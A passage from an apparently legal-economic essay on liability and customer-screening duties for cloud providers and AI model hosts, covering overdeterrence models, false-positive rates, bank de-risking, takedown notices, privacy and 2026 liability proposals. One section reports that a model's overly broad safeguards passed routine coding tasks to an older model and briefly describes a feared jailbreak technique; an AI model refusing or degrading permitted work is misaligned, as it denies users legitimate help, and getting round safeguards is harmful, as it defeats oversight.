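Defenders of customer checks can accept most of this evidence and still argue that imperfect screening is worthwhile. In the invented example, the 24 misusers who found another supplier still lost time, may have paid more and had to approach strangers who might report them. A fraudster with thin profits might give up after a few refusals, although a state-backed laboratory probably wouldn't.

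Screening also leaves records, which investigators use heavily. The IRS (2026), the US tax agency, says that suspicious activity reports named the main subject in nearly 80 percent of the criminal investigations it opened in fiscal year 2025. Investigators would have found many of those suspects without the reports, so a better measure of what the system adds is the share of investigations that began with a filing from a bank or other business, which was 11.7 percent. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to such filings in the same year, according to FinCEN, but nobody knows how many it would have arrested without them.

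Asking customers where chips are going can produce useful evidence even if they lie, because prosecutors can use the lie to show that the customer knew the sale was illegal. But the records are less useful if they don't identify the people responsible. The records in the North Korean weapons case led to the cook in Auckland, whom a court convicted of giving false addresses and soon released. The people who arranged the shipment were still unknown when *Global Shell Games* went to press.

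Many offenders are also careless enough that even a hurried reviewer could catch them. Most of Wonsover's supposed shareholders, for example, shared an address. Gatekeepers can also improve if they think they are being watched. When emails to American company-formation agents mentioned that the IRS enforced the rules, the share that led to an offer to form a company without ID fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent.

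The value of partial screening depends on the harm. If 100 fraudsters each steal about the same amount, stopping 16 of them prevents about 16 percent of the losses, which could easily exceed the cost of asking the questions. With biological weapons, one of the 84 customers who get through could do more damage than the screening prevented. The few models that could give real help with such weapons therefore need stricter control than a questionnaire.

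## How duties of inquiry shut out lawful customers

The two-month-old firm with no website is much more likely to be a start-up than a front, because start-ups are so common. A cloud provider that faces a heavy penalty for a mistake may refuse it anyway. This is overdeterrence, in which a penalty stops lawful and valuable activity along with the wrong it targets. Overdeterrence is harder to observe than a failure to catch misusers, because lawful customers who are refused usually just go away.

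### Why a provider refuses customers it should serve

Suppose a provider earns a margin *m* from a customer and has to pay *L* if the customer misuses the service. If the chance of misuse is *p*, the provider expects to make *m* − *pL* on the sale. It loses money on average, and so refuses, when:

*p* > *m* / *L*

Other people have a stake in the sale too. The customer and the people it serves gain a benefit *b*, and the victims of any misuse suffer harm *H*. Counting everybody, the sale is worth *m* + *b* − *pH*, so the provider should refuse only when:

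*p* > (*m* + *b*) / *H*

Suppose a provider earns a $200 margin on a customer, others gain $1,800 from the sale, and misuse would cause $1 million in harm, for which the provider is fully liable. The provider will refuse anyone whose chance of misuse is above one in 5,000, but it should refuse only those above one in 500. It wrongly refuses customers between the two cut-offs. For example, a customer with a one in 1,000 chance of misusing the service creates an expected harm of $1,000 and a total benefit of $2,000, but the provider refuses because its expected liability of $1,000 exceeds its $200 margin.

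The two cut-offs differ because the provider bears all of the harm but gets only a tenth of the benefit. They differ even when the provider judges the risk correctly and the penalty is no larger than the harm. Cutting its liability to $100,000 would make the cut-offs equal in this example, but lawmakers would have to know *b*, which varies from customer to customer.

With no liability at all, a provider would make the opposite error and serve customers it should refuse. It gains from every sale, so it would accept a customer with a 5 percent chance of misuse, risking $50,000 of expected harm for $2,000 of benefits. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that American judges and legislators have worried far too much about the first error and too little about this one. They shielded online platforms because they assumed that liability would chill innovation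 and that market incentives would make platforms police bad actors anyway. Spier and Van Loo reject both assumptions. Many victims never deal with the platform, for instance, so it loses no business when they are harmed.

They also cite research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on medical devices, which found that high liability on average encouraged innovation more than it discouraged it, because it raised demand for new technology. This is good evidence that liability does not always hold innovation back. It is less reassuring about gatekeepers, because a cloud provider that fears a lawsuit can turn the customer away, whereas a doctor with the same fear can buy a better device.

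Asking questions can reduce the number of wrongful refusals. Suppose a check catches 90 percent of misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful customers. Among applicants with a one in 1,000 chance of misuse, nearly 99 percent pass, and the chance of misuse among those who pass is about one in 10,000. That is below the provider's cut-off, so the provider now serves people it would otherwise have refused. It expects to make about $98 per applicant before paying for the check, so the check is worth running if it costs less than that.

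The provider would turn away smaller customers. If the margin were $50 instead of $200, it would lose money on the same applicants even if the check were free, because it would still have to pay for the misusers who got through. A defence for providers that had checked properly would change that result.

### Raising the price for everyone

A provider that can't tell lawful customers from wrongdoers may raise its prices instead of refusing anyone. Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that higher prices may drive out only the law-abiding, even though they seem like a good way to screen out wrongdoers.

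In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000 customers who each pay $200, just enough to cover its costs. Five of them are misusers, and each will cost it $20,000 in liability. To cover the extra $100,000, the provider raises its price to $300. Of the 995 lawful customers, 500 will pay at most $280, so they leave. The remaining 500 customers now have to cover the same $100,000, which raises the price to $400. The other 495 lawful customers will pay at most $380, so they leave too. With only the five misusers left, the price rises to $20,200. Each misuser expects to gain only $5,000 from the service, so they also leave, and the provider has no customers.

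Real markets seldom collapse this completely, and Hamdani accepts that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, which works against the price effect. Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, are more optimistic about higher prices. In their model, some firms on a platform are harmful and can't pay for all the damage they do. Making the platform liable for the unpaid damage gives it more reason to raise its prices and audit firms, and both can deter the harmful ones.

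Which customers leave first depends on how much they want the service. A spammer who makes a fraction of a cent per message will probably give up before a hospital does. A barred company that can't get chips anywhere else will put up with more than nearly any other customer.

Questions can deter misusers more than lawful customers, whereas a higher price costs both the same. A request to name the company's owners may take a lawful firm an hour of paperwork but end the deal for a front company. This advantage over prices shrinks if the questions are long or if lawful customers also have good reasons not to answer them.

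### Most of the people a check flags are innocent

Suppose a model host has a million customers, 100 of them misusers, and uses the same check as before, which catches 90 percent of misusers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Lawful customers | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

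The host has flagged 10,089 people, and fewer than 1 percent of them are misusers. Lawful customers outnumber misusers by about 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate means many lawful customers are wrongly flagged. For half the flags to be right, the check could wrongly flag only about one lawful customer in 11,000. Few checks on documents or behaviour are likely to be that accurate.

Refusing customers can be justified even when few of them would have misused the service. With the figures used earlier, turning away all 10,089 people would cost about $20 million in lost benefits and prevent $90 million of harm. If each misuse did only $100,000 of harm, the same refusals would prevent $9 million of harm at the same cost. A check accurate enough to justify refusals over serious cyberattacks may therefore be too inaccurate to justify closing accounts over minor fraud.

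The host could also review flagged customers a second time before refusing them. If this review were independent and as accurate as the first check, it would clear 9,899 of the lawful customers and mistakenly clear 9 of the misusers. At an hour per case, this would take about five full-time reviewers. With harm back at $1 million per misuser, the cleared customers would bring almost $20 million of benefits against $9 million of harm, so the review is worthwhile for society. But the host would earn less than $2 million from the people it let back in and owe $9 million for the nine misusers. It does better to skip the review and refuse everyone the first check flagged, much as a bank that fears fines does better to report everyone.

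### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

In June 2026, a US order aimed at foreigners caused Americans to lose access to two AI models as well. The order was to bar a class of people rather than to question customers, but it is still the clearest example in AI of a company that had to exclude some customers and couldn't tell which ones they were.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It cited national security but did not explain the concern in any detail. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed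 it came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic suspended both models for every customer, although CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. The company did so because the order took effect immediately and, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available. Even the identity checks that AI companies now use would not have solved the problem in most cases, because an American driving licence doesn't prove citizenship.

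The administration feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic understood that the concern was about one technique, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. But if its description is accurate, the suspension prevented very little harm, because anyone looking for those flaws could have used another company's model.

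In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove reports that Anthropic agreed to give the government future models to test before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

Lawful users still faced limits after Fable 5 returned. It would pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). Many users had complained before the suspension that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

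Nobody seems to have calculated the total losses from the suspension. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, but most of them could have switched to another Anthropic model or a competitor's. They lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the best alternative, for less than three weeks. Someone writing an email would have lost almost nothing, but a company that had just built a product on Fable 5 could have lost a lot.

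Much of the harm to lawful customers came from the short deadline. With a month's notice, Anthropic could have asked customers to prove their citizenship and kept serving those who did. The partial release of Mythos 5 suggests that checking customers is much easier when there are few of them, since someone can check a hundred organizations individually. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that evaluate users' nationality. Such controls would let Americans keep their access next time, but they wouldn't help lawful foreign users and would make it easier for the government to exclude them.

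### Small companies that lost their public share prices

The best measurements of how much a gatekeeper rule harms lawful businesses come from the stock market. The shares of about 10,000 American and foreign companies trade "over the counter", through brokers instead of on an exchange. Since 1971, the SEC's Rule 15c2-11 has required a broker to review basic information about such a company before quoting a price for its shares. The broker must have a reasonable basis for believing the information is accurate and comes from a reliable source.

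For decades, an exception to the rule let brokers keep quoting a share that others had already been quoting, even if the company published no information, had stopped operating or no longer existed. When the SEC tightened the rule in September 2020, it counted 9,895 companies with shares quoted over the counter and found public information for 6,886 of them, according to its *Publication or Submission of Quotations Without Specified Information*. From 28 September 2021, brokers generally could not publish quotes for a company unless current information about it was public.

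Bartlett and Honigsberg (2025), in *When Disclosure Pays*, followed more than 3,000 securities whose issuers had not been providing current information. About 800 companies started disclosing before the deadline. The rest lost their public quotes and moved to an "Expert Market", where brokers can quote only unsolicited customer orders and the public can't see the quotes.

| | Companies that disclosed | Companies that did not |
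|---|---|---|
| Brokers making a market in the shares | Increased | Fell from nearly six to fewer than three on average |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | Narrowed | Cost of buying and reselling rose sharply |
| Shares with both a buying and a selling price on offer | No figure reported | Fell from about 90 percent to under 15 percent |

The companies that disclosed benefited. Even when they reported a bigger loss than in their previous disclosure, their share prices rose by an average of 19.5 percent in three days, after adjusting for market movements. Investors seem to have valued the commitment to disclose, or the certainty that the shares would keep a public price, more than they disliked the bigger losses.

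The companies that stayed silent might not have made the same gains, because each company chose whether to disclose, and those that expected to gain most were the most likely to do so. Preparing accounts costs money, and some companies may have had too few investors to make it worthwhile. An earlier study, *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, examined a similar requirement for companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an older quotation system. It found that the cost was significant for smaller companies and forced them off the system.

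Shareholders bore much of the loss, although they had no say in it. A company's insiders decide whether it will disclose, as Bartlett and Honigsberg write in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. If the company did not disclose, ordinary investors had shares that were much harder to sell, even if no one had done anything wrong.

The study measured trading and prices, not fraud, so it doesn't show how many of the companies that lost their quotes were shells or scams. The SEC cites 1,880 litigated cases involving over-the-counter shares between 2005 and mid-2011 as evidence of fraud in this market, but 61 percent were for late or missing filings and only 8 percent were for pump-and-dump schemes. A company that discloses nothing can commit fraud more easily, but many such companies may have been badly run or dormant rather than dishonest.

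Under the rule, a company that lost its public quote could get it back by publishing a known list of information, and a duty on AI companies could copy that feature. A start-up has no such route if a cloud provider refuses it and won't say why.

### Banks that drop whole groups of customers

Banks sometimes turn away an entire country or type of business because they decide that checking those customers isn't worth the trouble, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013, Barclays told many money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts, citing the risk of money laundering. One was Dahabshiil, the main firm that Somalis abroad used to send money home. Somalia had almost no working banks, so families there had few other ways to receive the money. Dahabshiil won a court injunction that delayed the closure, but Barclays did not have to keep it as a customer permanently.

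The refusal model explains why a bank would do this. A small money-transfer firm pays the bank modest fees, but any of the firm's customers could be a launderer, and the fines for missing one can run to hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank also gets none of the benefit that the transfers bring to a family in Somalia.

Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, adds that banks can push each other into excessive caution. Suppose two banks both check customers about as carefully as they should. If one becomes visibly stricter, launderers will move to the other. The second bank now has riskier customers, so it tightens its checks to match. Both end up spending more and refusing more people, and neither gains an advantage. Huang sees this in the Caribbean, where some banks have left instead of staying for a larger share of the market.

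People with risky profiles are often those who already struggle to get an account, and Huang notes that losing one can deepen poverty. Neither the bank nor the customer it refuses bears all of that harm, so they can't solve the problem by bargaining. The argument is mostly theoretical, and some of the accounts that banks closed surely belonged to launderers.

The November 2026 chip rule could easily lead cloud providers to turn away lawful customers too. A provider that earns little from Chinese-owned customers may find it simpler to refuse every company with a Chinese shareholder than to trace each one's ultimate parent, even though the rule was not meant to cover all of those companies.

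### Lawful files that disappear after a complaint

Online hosts have long faced this kind of pressure under copyright law. In April 2000, the rock band Metallica sued Yale University because its students were using Napster to copy music. Yale immediately blocked Napster. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, uses the case to show how a gatekeeper's interests differ from its users'. Yale faced the lawsuit, but its students lost any lawful use they had been making of Napster.

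He gives the example of a host that stores photographs for a fixed fee. Each photograph is worth $200 to its owner (the dollar signs are added here), and one in ten infringes copyright, causing $1,000 of harm. The host is strictly liable for that harm and can choose between two filters, each costing $20 per photograph.

| Filter | Infringing photographs caught | Lawful photographs removed | Host's expected cost per photograph | Net value per photograph, counting everyone |
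|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| A | 50% | 0% | $70 | $120 |
| B | 60% | 10% | $60 | $110 |

Filter A is best for everyone overall, but the host picks filter B because it catches slightly more infringement and the host loses nothing when it removes a lawful photograph. Someone running their own website would have chosen filter A.

Field evidence suggests that hosts remove lawful material without much thought. In 2004, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put an out-of-copyright text by a nineteenth-century author on pages hosted by ten internet providers. It then complained to each provider from a free email account, posing as the copyright owner. Seven took the text down. Ten providers are too few to give a reliable rate, but any of them could have found that the complaint was false by reading the page, which named the author and said that the work was in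 the public domain.

Complaints to hosts are often flawed. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine. About 4 percent pointed to material that clearly did not match the work in question, and 28 percent raised other doubts about their validity. These figures show how many questionable requests a host has to sort through. They don't measure how much lawful material was removed, because the study did not assess Google's responses.

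Hamdani does not conclude that every gatekeeper will be overcautious. An auction site that takes a percentage of each sale loses money when it removes a lawful listing, so its interests are fairly close to its sellers'. A university that gives students free internet access has no such financial incentive to keep lawful material online. Competition can also help if customers avoid hosts that remove too much, although customers may not discover that a host does this until it removes their own material.

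The same difference exists across the AI supply chain. A cloud provider that refuses a customer for a thousand chips gives up about $17 million a year, so it has a strong reason to look more closely before refusing. A site that stores model files for free has a margin close to zero. In the refusal model, its cut-off is therefore also close to zero, and almost any suspicion would lead it to delete a file. Students, hobbyists and academic researchers mostly rely on free hosting.

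### Privacy and anonymous speech

Some people lose out even when a provider accepts them, because they have to hand over information that can leak. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that hackers had broken into an outside company it used for customer support and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of those users had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. A stolen passport scan can help a fraudster for years, because a passport is harder to replace than a password. A duty of inquiry that makes thousands of companies collect such documents may therefore enable some of the fraud it is meant to prevent.

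Record-keeping duties can also shut out lawful customers. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it retain their data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, and said this carried "real costs" in its relations with them. A law firm or hospital may be unable to accept such a requirement because it has promised its own clients that no outside company will store their information.

People also ask AI models questions they would not ask under their own names, such as how to leave a violent partner, what a symptom means or how to report an employer's crimes. If the host has checked their passports, a hacker or a curious employee could link the questions to them, and a court could order the host to do so. Some people will decide not to ask, and providers' records of refused customers will not include them.

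American constitutional law gives anonymous speech considerable protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, under which the state had fined a woman for handing out leaflets against a school tax. An identity check at a cloud provider intrudes less, since only the provider knows the customer's name and the customer can still publish anonymously. The objection that such checks end anonymity is weak for a business renting hundreds of chips, which has already signed a contract and given its bank details, but much stronger for an individual who wants to use a chatbot or download a model.

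These harms depend heavily on how much customer data the provider has to keep. A provider could confirm that a passport is genuine, record the check and delete the scan. Investigators would then have less to work with, so a lawmaker who wants useful records has to accept some risk of a leak.

### Small developers and foreign researchers

Questions burden small customers proportionally more than large ones. If answering a questionnaire and finding the documents takes ten hours, that is trivial for a company with a compliance department but a serious interruption for two founders. Reviewing a small customer also costs the provider more relative to the revenue at stake. A $500 review hardly matters on a contract worth $17 million a year, but no provider will spend $500 to win a customer who brings in $200.

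Lawful start-ups also look like fronts, because most companies in their first months have red flags such as a home address and little presence online. Suppose, with invented figures, that one new applicant in 1,000 is a front, and that 80 percent of fronts and 20 percent of genuine start-ups have no website. A missing website then raises the chance that an applicant is a front to about one in 250. That is a good reason to ask another question, but refusing every applicant without a website would turn away about 250 genuine start-ups for each front.

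Established AI companies may not mind if duties of inquiry keep competitors out. They already have the accreditation, client references and years in business that a careful gatekeeper looks for. Some run their own data centers, so they would not have to satisfy an outside provider.

Foreign researchers have a different problem, because no answer they give can change their nationality. The June order treated a French biologist in Boston, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and a Chinese intelligence officer alike. It also shut out people who make AI safer, since Anthropic's own foreign staff lost access to models they had helped build or test. The November chip rule is more careful, because it depends on where a company's parent is based and not on its employees' nationality.

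### When the harm would be catastrophic

Supporters of strict checks can concede all these burdens and argue that a pandemic would be far worse. The refusal model supports them up to a point. If the potential harm is $10 billion instead of $1 million, and the total benefit of serving a customer is still $2,000, the provider should refuse anyone whose chance of misuse is above one in five million. Hardly any stranger could be shown to fall below that threshold without a thorough check.

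With harm on this scale, liability may make the provider too lenient rather than too strict. A provider with $50 million in assets can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. With a margin of $200, it would keep serving customers until their chance of misuse reached one in 250,000, twenty times the proper limit. The case for requiring the provider to ask questions before any harm occurs is then much stronger.

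But the reply depends on the refusal preventing the catastrophe. If a misuser could get the same help from another model, turning them away prevents little harm, and only that smaller amount belongs in the formula. This was Anthropic's complaint about the June order. The reply also holds only if lawful users lose modest benefits, which is often untrue of the most dangerous tools. Refusing those users can itself cause serious harm, because a model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for the people who have to fix them, and a laboratory working on a vaccine may need the same knowledge as one working on a weapon.

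Nobody can measure a chance of one in five million, either. An official who multiplies a guess that small by a large enough harm can justify excluding almost anyone, so anyone making this argument needs some evidence that the service in question gives real help with the weapon in question. Where that evidence exists, as it might for a model that designs viruses, the service usually has few lawful customers, and they can tolerate weeks of questions.

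## Choosing the penalty, the defence and the safe harbour

A heavier penalty usually makes a gatekeeper miss fewer misusers but refuse more lawful customers. Lawmakers can improve that trade-off by changing what the penalty punishes and how a careful company can avoid it. Securities scholars debated both choices long before anyone proposed gatekeeper duties for AI.

### Strict liability with a limit

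In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), the law professor Frank Partnoy proposed abolishing the due diligence defence that underwriters and auditors have under Section 11. A gatekeeper would owe a fixed share of whatever the issuer paid investors over a fraud, however carefully the gatekeeper had checked. It would choose the share in advance and disclose it, subject to a legal minimum such as its fee or 1 to 5 percent of the issuer's liability. A bank that chose 10 percent would owe $5 million if the issuer settled for $50 million.

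Partnoy mainly wanted to avoid the cost of litigating whether a gatekeeper had taken enough care. The SEC's Rule 176 lists circumstances that bear on whether an investigation was reasonable, such as the type of security, but he knew of no court that had dismissed a Section 11 claim because of the rule. He also thought the vague standard protected big firms, because an underwriter that relies on a little-known law firm risks looking careless in court and so pays more for a famous one. A vague duty on cloud providers could similarly lead them all to buy identity checks from the same few companies.

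*Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes and criticizes Coffee's version, in which gatekeepers other than lawyers would be strictly liable up to a multiple, perhaps ten, of the most they had recently earned from the client in a year. Coffee expected the few big audit firms to settle on the minimum share under Partnoy's scheme, and feared that even a small share of a huge loss could bankrupt one of them. Partnoy replied that investors could easily compare published percentages, and that securities settlements then averaged only about $15 million to $25 million.

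He also objected that Coffee's gatekeeper would owe the same multiple whether a fraud did $100 or $100 million of harm. Under a true cap, the gatekeeper would owe less for a small fraud, but the objection holds for very large ones. Companies could also argue about what counts as revenue. Ten times what Andersen earned from Enron in 2000 is about $520 million, but the figure is less than half that if only audit fees count.

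Partnoy's formula would work badly for AI misuse because it depends on the wrongdoer paying. A front company that vanishes pays its victims nothing, so a provider liable for 10 percent of that amount would also owe nothing. Coffee's cap still works when the customer has vanished, but it depends on the price of the service. A fraudster who rents one chip for an hour at $2 would expose the provider to $20 of liability, and a site that stores model files for free would face none.

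The cap would at least stop providers from refusing small customers first. If a provider's margin is 10 percent of revenue and its liability is ten times revenue, it loses money only when the chance of misuse exceeds 1 percent, whatever the size of the order. This threshold is too lenient when the harm is large. In the earlier refusal example, a sale is worth $2,000 in total ($200 to the provider and $1,800 to others) and misuse does $1 million of harm. The provider should therefore refuse anyone whose chance of misuse is above 0.2 percent ($2,000 divided by $1 million), but with this cap it would serve customers up to 1 percent.

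### Paying gatekeepers to catch wrongdoing

Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, argues that the law threatens gatekeepers but never rewards them, and that threats can discourage useful work. Auditors have long resisted responsibility for detecting fraud, and gatekeepers generally fear that showing they can do a task will make them liable for failing at it. He cites two proposals for rewards. Hamdani and Kraakman suggested letting outside directors claim a payment after a scandal if they proved they had done their jobs properly. David McGowan proposed immunity for securities lawyers who were the first to report a violation.

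A reward could also correct one of the worst effects of liability, which is that it can lead hosts to refuse lawful customers. In the earlier example, the host with a million customers was better off refusing all 10,089 people its check had flagged than reviewing them again. Suppose the government paid $10,000 for each confirmed misuser. A second review at $50 a person would cost about $504,000 and identify 81 misusers, worth $810,000 in rewards, so the host would have a reason to separate them from the lawful customers.

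A reward for catching misusers pays a host nothing for deterring them, and the host might let a suspect continue to collect better proof. A reward also does little to change a host that does not want to investigate. Rewards therefore make more sense alongside a duty of inquiry than in place of one.

### Strict liability in the AI debate

In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) rejects strict liability for firms that certify AI compliance, whether they are established auditors, specialist start-ups or officially accredited bodies. Financial auditors work with fairly settled concepts, but researchers still disagree about what makes a model "fair" or "explainable", so a certifier may not know in advance what a court will call an error. New certifiers also have no reputation to lose and may win business by approving too much. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Langenbucher predicts that strict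 liability would lead certifiers to "overinclusive and inefficient monitoring". She would instead require them to disclose their testing methods in aggregate and set rules on their accreditation and independence.

A certifier sells an opinion about whether its client follows the law, while a cloud provider or model host sells a service and doesn't vouch for the buyer. The provider's most basic question, who owns this company, has a definite answer, so the objection about unsettled standards is weak there. That objection is much stronger if the law requires a host to judge whether a customer's research is dangerous. Reputation also restrains cloud providers less than it restrains auditors, so they need a legal penalty more.

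The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a model bill that would impose strict liability on a different group, the developers of the most powerful AI systems, when those systems cause catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's labs. People harmed by a cloud customer would have the same difficulty proving the provider's negligence, since the provider holds the records. Lawmakers could solve that more narrowly by making the provider prove that it questioned the customer, as brokers must.

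### The FAIRR Act and the cheapest person to prevent harm

The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction (FAIRR) Act, a Senate bill from Gary Gensler's time as SEC chair, came closer to a due diligence defence. It would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Because of that exception, the bill did not propose strict liability in the usual sense, although Gensler read it that way.

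Jack Solowey of the libertarian Cato Institute argues against the bill in The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*. He starts from the principle that the law should hold liable whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A brokerage that uses a general AI model has its own compliance staff, who know securities law and what the firm is doing. Even an amateur investor can get legal advice about one planned trade for less than the AI company would spend guarding against every possible violation.

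This argument works well for honest mistakes but not for fraud, because a fraudster already knows the scheme is illegal and won't pay a lawyer to prevent it. After the fraudster, the host may be the one who can stop the fraud most easily, if a simple question or a look at unusual activity would expose it.

Solowey also objects that the bill would attribute the user's state of mind to the AI company, although private securities fraud claims normally require intent. A duty of inquiry avoids that problem because it penalizes the company for failing to ask, without assuming that it meant to deceive investors. He warns too that plaintiffs would pursue the richest defendant, whoever was most to blame. That objection is harder to answer if the penalty is damages for the whole loss. A fine based on the company's own failure would leave the fraudster responsible for the rest of the loss.

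### Ball's shield and Weil's insurance

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes the opposite approach. An AI developer could volunteer for oversight by a government-licensed private body, which would set safety standards and audit the developer once a year. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

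Ball compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company. He points to Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American harmed by Manus would find Anthropic the easiest of the three companies to sue, even if it had contributed least. The telephone comparison is weaker for a host that chooses which customers get a hacking tool.

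The shield would reduce wrongful refusals, since a protected company risks little by serving an unusual customer. Its effect on missed misuse would depend on the private body's standards. A stockbroker has to earn an exemption for each sale, but Ball's developer would earn protection for its whole business, and would keep it even after carelessly missing a red flag about one customer, unless the carelessness was gross.

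Under Ball's proposal, the government could revoke a lax certifying body's licence, and every company the body had certified would lose its protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid lenient bodies. Ball also offers weaker versions of the protection, such as a shield that covers only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, or a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could rebut.

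In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that this would be enough, because developers would still choose and pay the bodies that judge them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. He adds that a liability shield encourages a company to do only what it must to qualify for it. A California bill along these lines, SB 813, failed in 2026, but Connecticut has approved a pilot in which certification helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

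Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approves a careless developer pays for the mistake, while a paid certifier usually doesn't. Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect extreme catastrophes, because the losses would bankrupt the insurer too. If lawmakers extended the idea to cloud providers, they would also have to watch for wrongful refusals. The insurer would pay for misuse but wouldn't benefit from serving a start-up, so it might tell the provider to avoid start-ups altogether.

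### The 2026 federal bills

The three main federal proposals of 2026 focus on developers. Weil reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the other two. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

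None of these provisions requires a cloud provider, model host or app store to question its customers, although smaller clauses could still affect these companies. A company that runs its own model for customers would be covered as a developer. Liability for a model's unintended actions also seems not to cover a customer's deliberate use of a model for fraud. None of the three was law in early December.

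### Fixed questions or reasonable care

Langenbucher describes a breast-implant scandal that shows the trouble with a vague duty to check. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer, filled implants with industrial silicone instead of medical silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had relied on documents supplied by the company to assess its compliance with EU rules. A woman who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

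The EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to read such records or make surprise inspections, and left liability to national law. Germany's highest civil court found that TÜV had met its obligations, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. EU rules now require unannounced visits, so certifiers at least know they must make them.

A fixed list also helps lawful customers, who can prepare their documents before they apply. But people planning misuse can read it too, and a company may stop asking questions once it has completed the list. Lawmakers could require a short set of questions for every customer above a threshold and further inquiry when the answers raise a red flag, much as a stockbroker's duty to inquire grows when a sale looks more suspicious.

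The threshold should measure something the gatekeeper can see. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses, and a model host can see which capabilities a customer requests. Ball notes that several thresholds based on training computation missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate whole companies instead of individual models. That works better for a few large developers than for gatekeepers, who need to distinguish between thousands of customers.

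### Penalties for not asking and penalties for harm

A penalty for harm leaves a company free to find the cheapest way to prevent it. But it can be imposed only after someone has suffered the harm and traced it to the customer. A regulator can enforce a penalty for not asking by inspecting a provider's files, even if nothing has gone wrong. This penalty also causes fewer wrongful refusals, because a provider that has asked its questions risks less by making the sale.

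A penalty only for failing to ask would let a provider ask, get an alarming answer and serve the customer anyway. The law therefore needs a second, heavier penalty for serving a customer whose answers gave the provider reason to know of the misuse.

The fine for not asking also has to be large enough to make asking worthwhile. Suppose a provider expects its questions to drive away a customer who would bring in $1.7 million of profit, and the regulator discovers one omission in ten. The fine would then have to exceed $17 million. SB 1047's maximum of $50,000 for a first violation would be trivial for an order of that size. But $17 million would be excessive for a host that skipped a question to a $20 customer, so lawmakers could tie the fine to the value of the order.

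### A safe harbour for documented inquiry

A safe harbour can protect a provider that keeps a record of what it asked, what the customer answered, how staff checked the answer and why they approved the order. To prevent empty paperwork, it should not cover a provider that ignored a contradiction in its own file. It should also lapse if the provider does nothing about a new red flag.

This would help small customers most. The provider with a $50 margin in the earlier example could not afford to pay for the harm done by misusers its check missed. With a safe harbour, it would serve everyone who passed, as long as the check cost less than about $49. But victims of misusers who passed might have nobody with money to sue. Lawmakers could compensate these victims from a fund financed by the fines, though it would run short after a large attack.

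### Shared warnings and appeals

Ball suggests that a government or private body could pass safety information between AI companies, since antitrust law can discourage them from sharing it directly. Such a body could also pass on warnings about customers. These would make it harder for a misuser refused by one provider to switch to another, but they would also spread mistakes.

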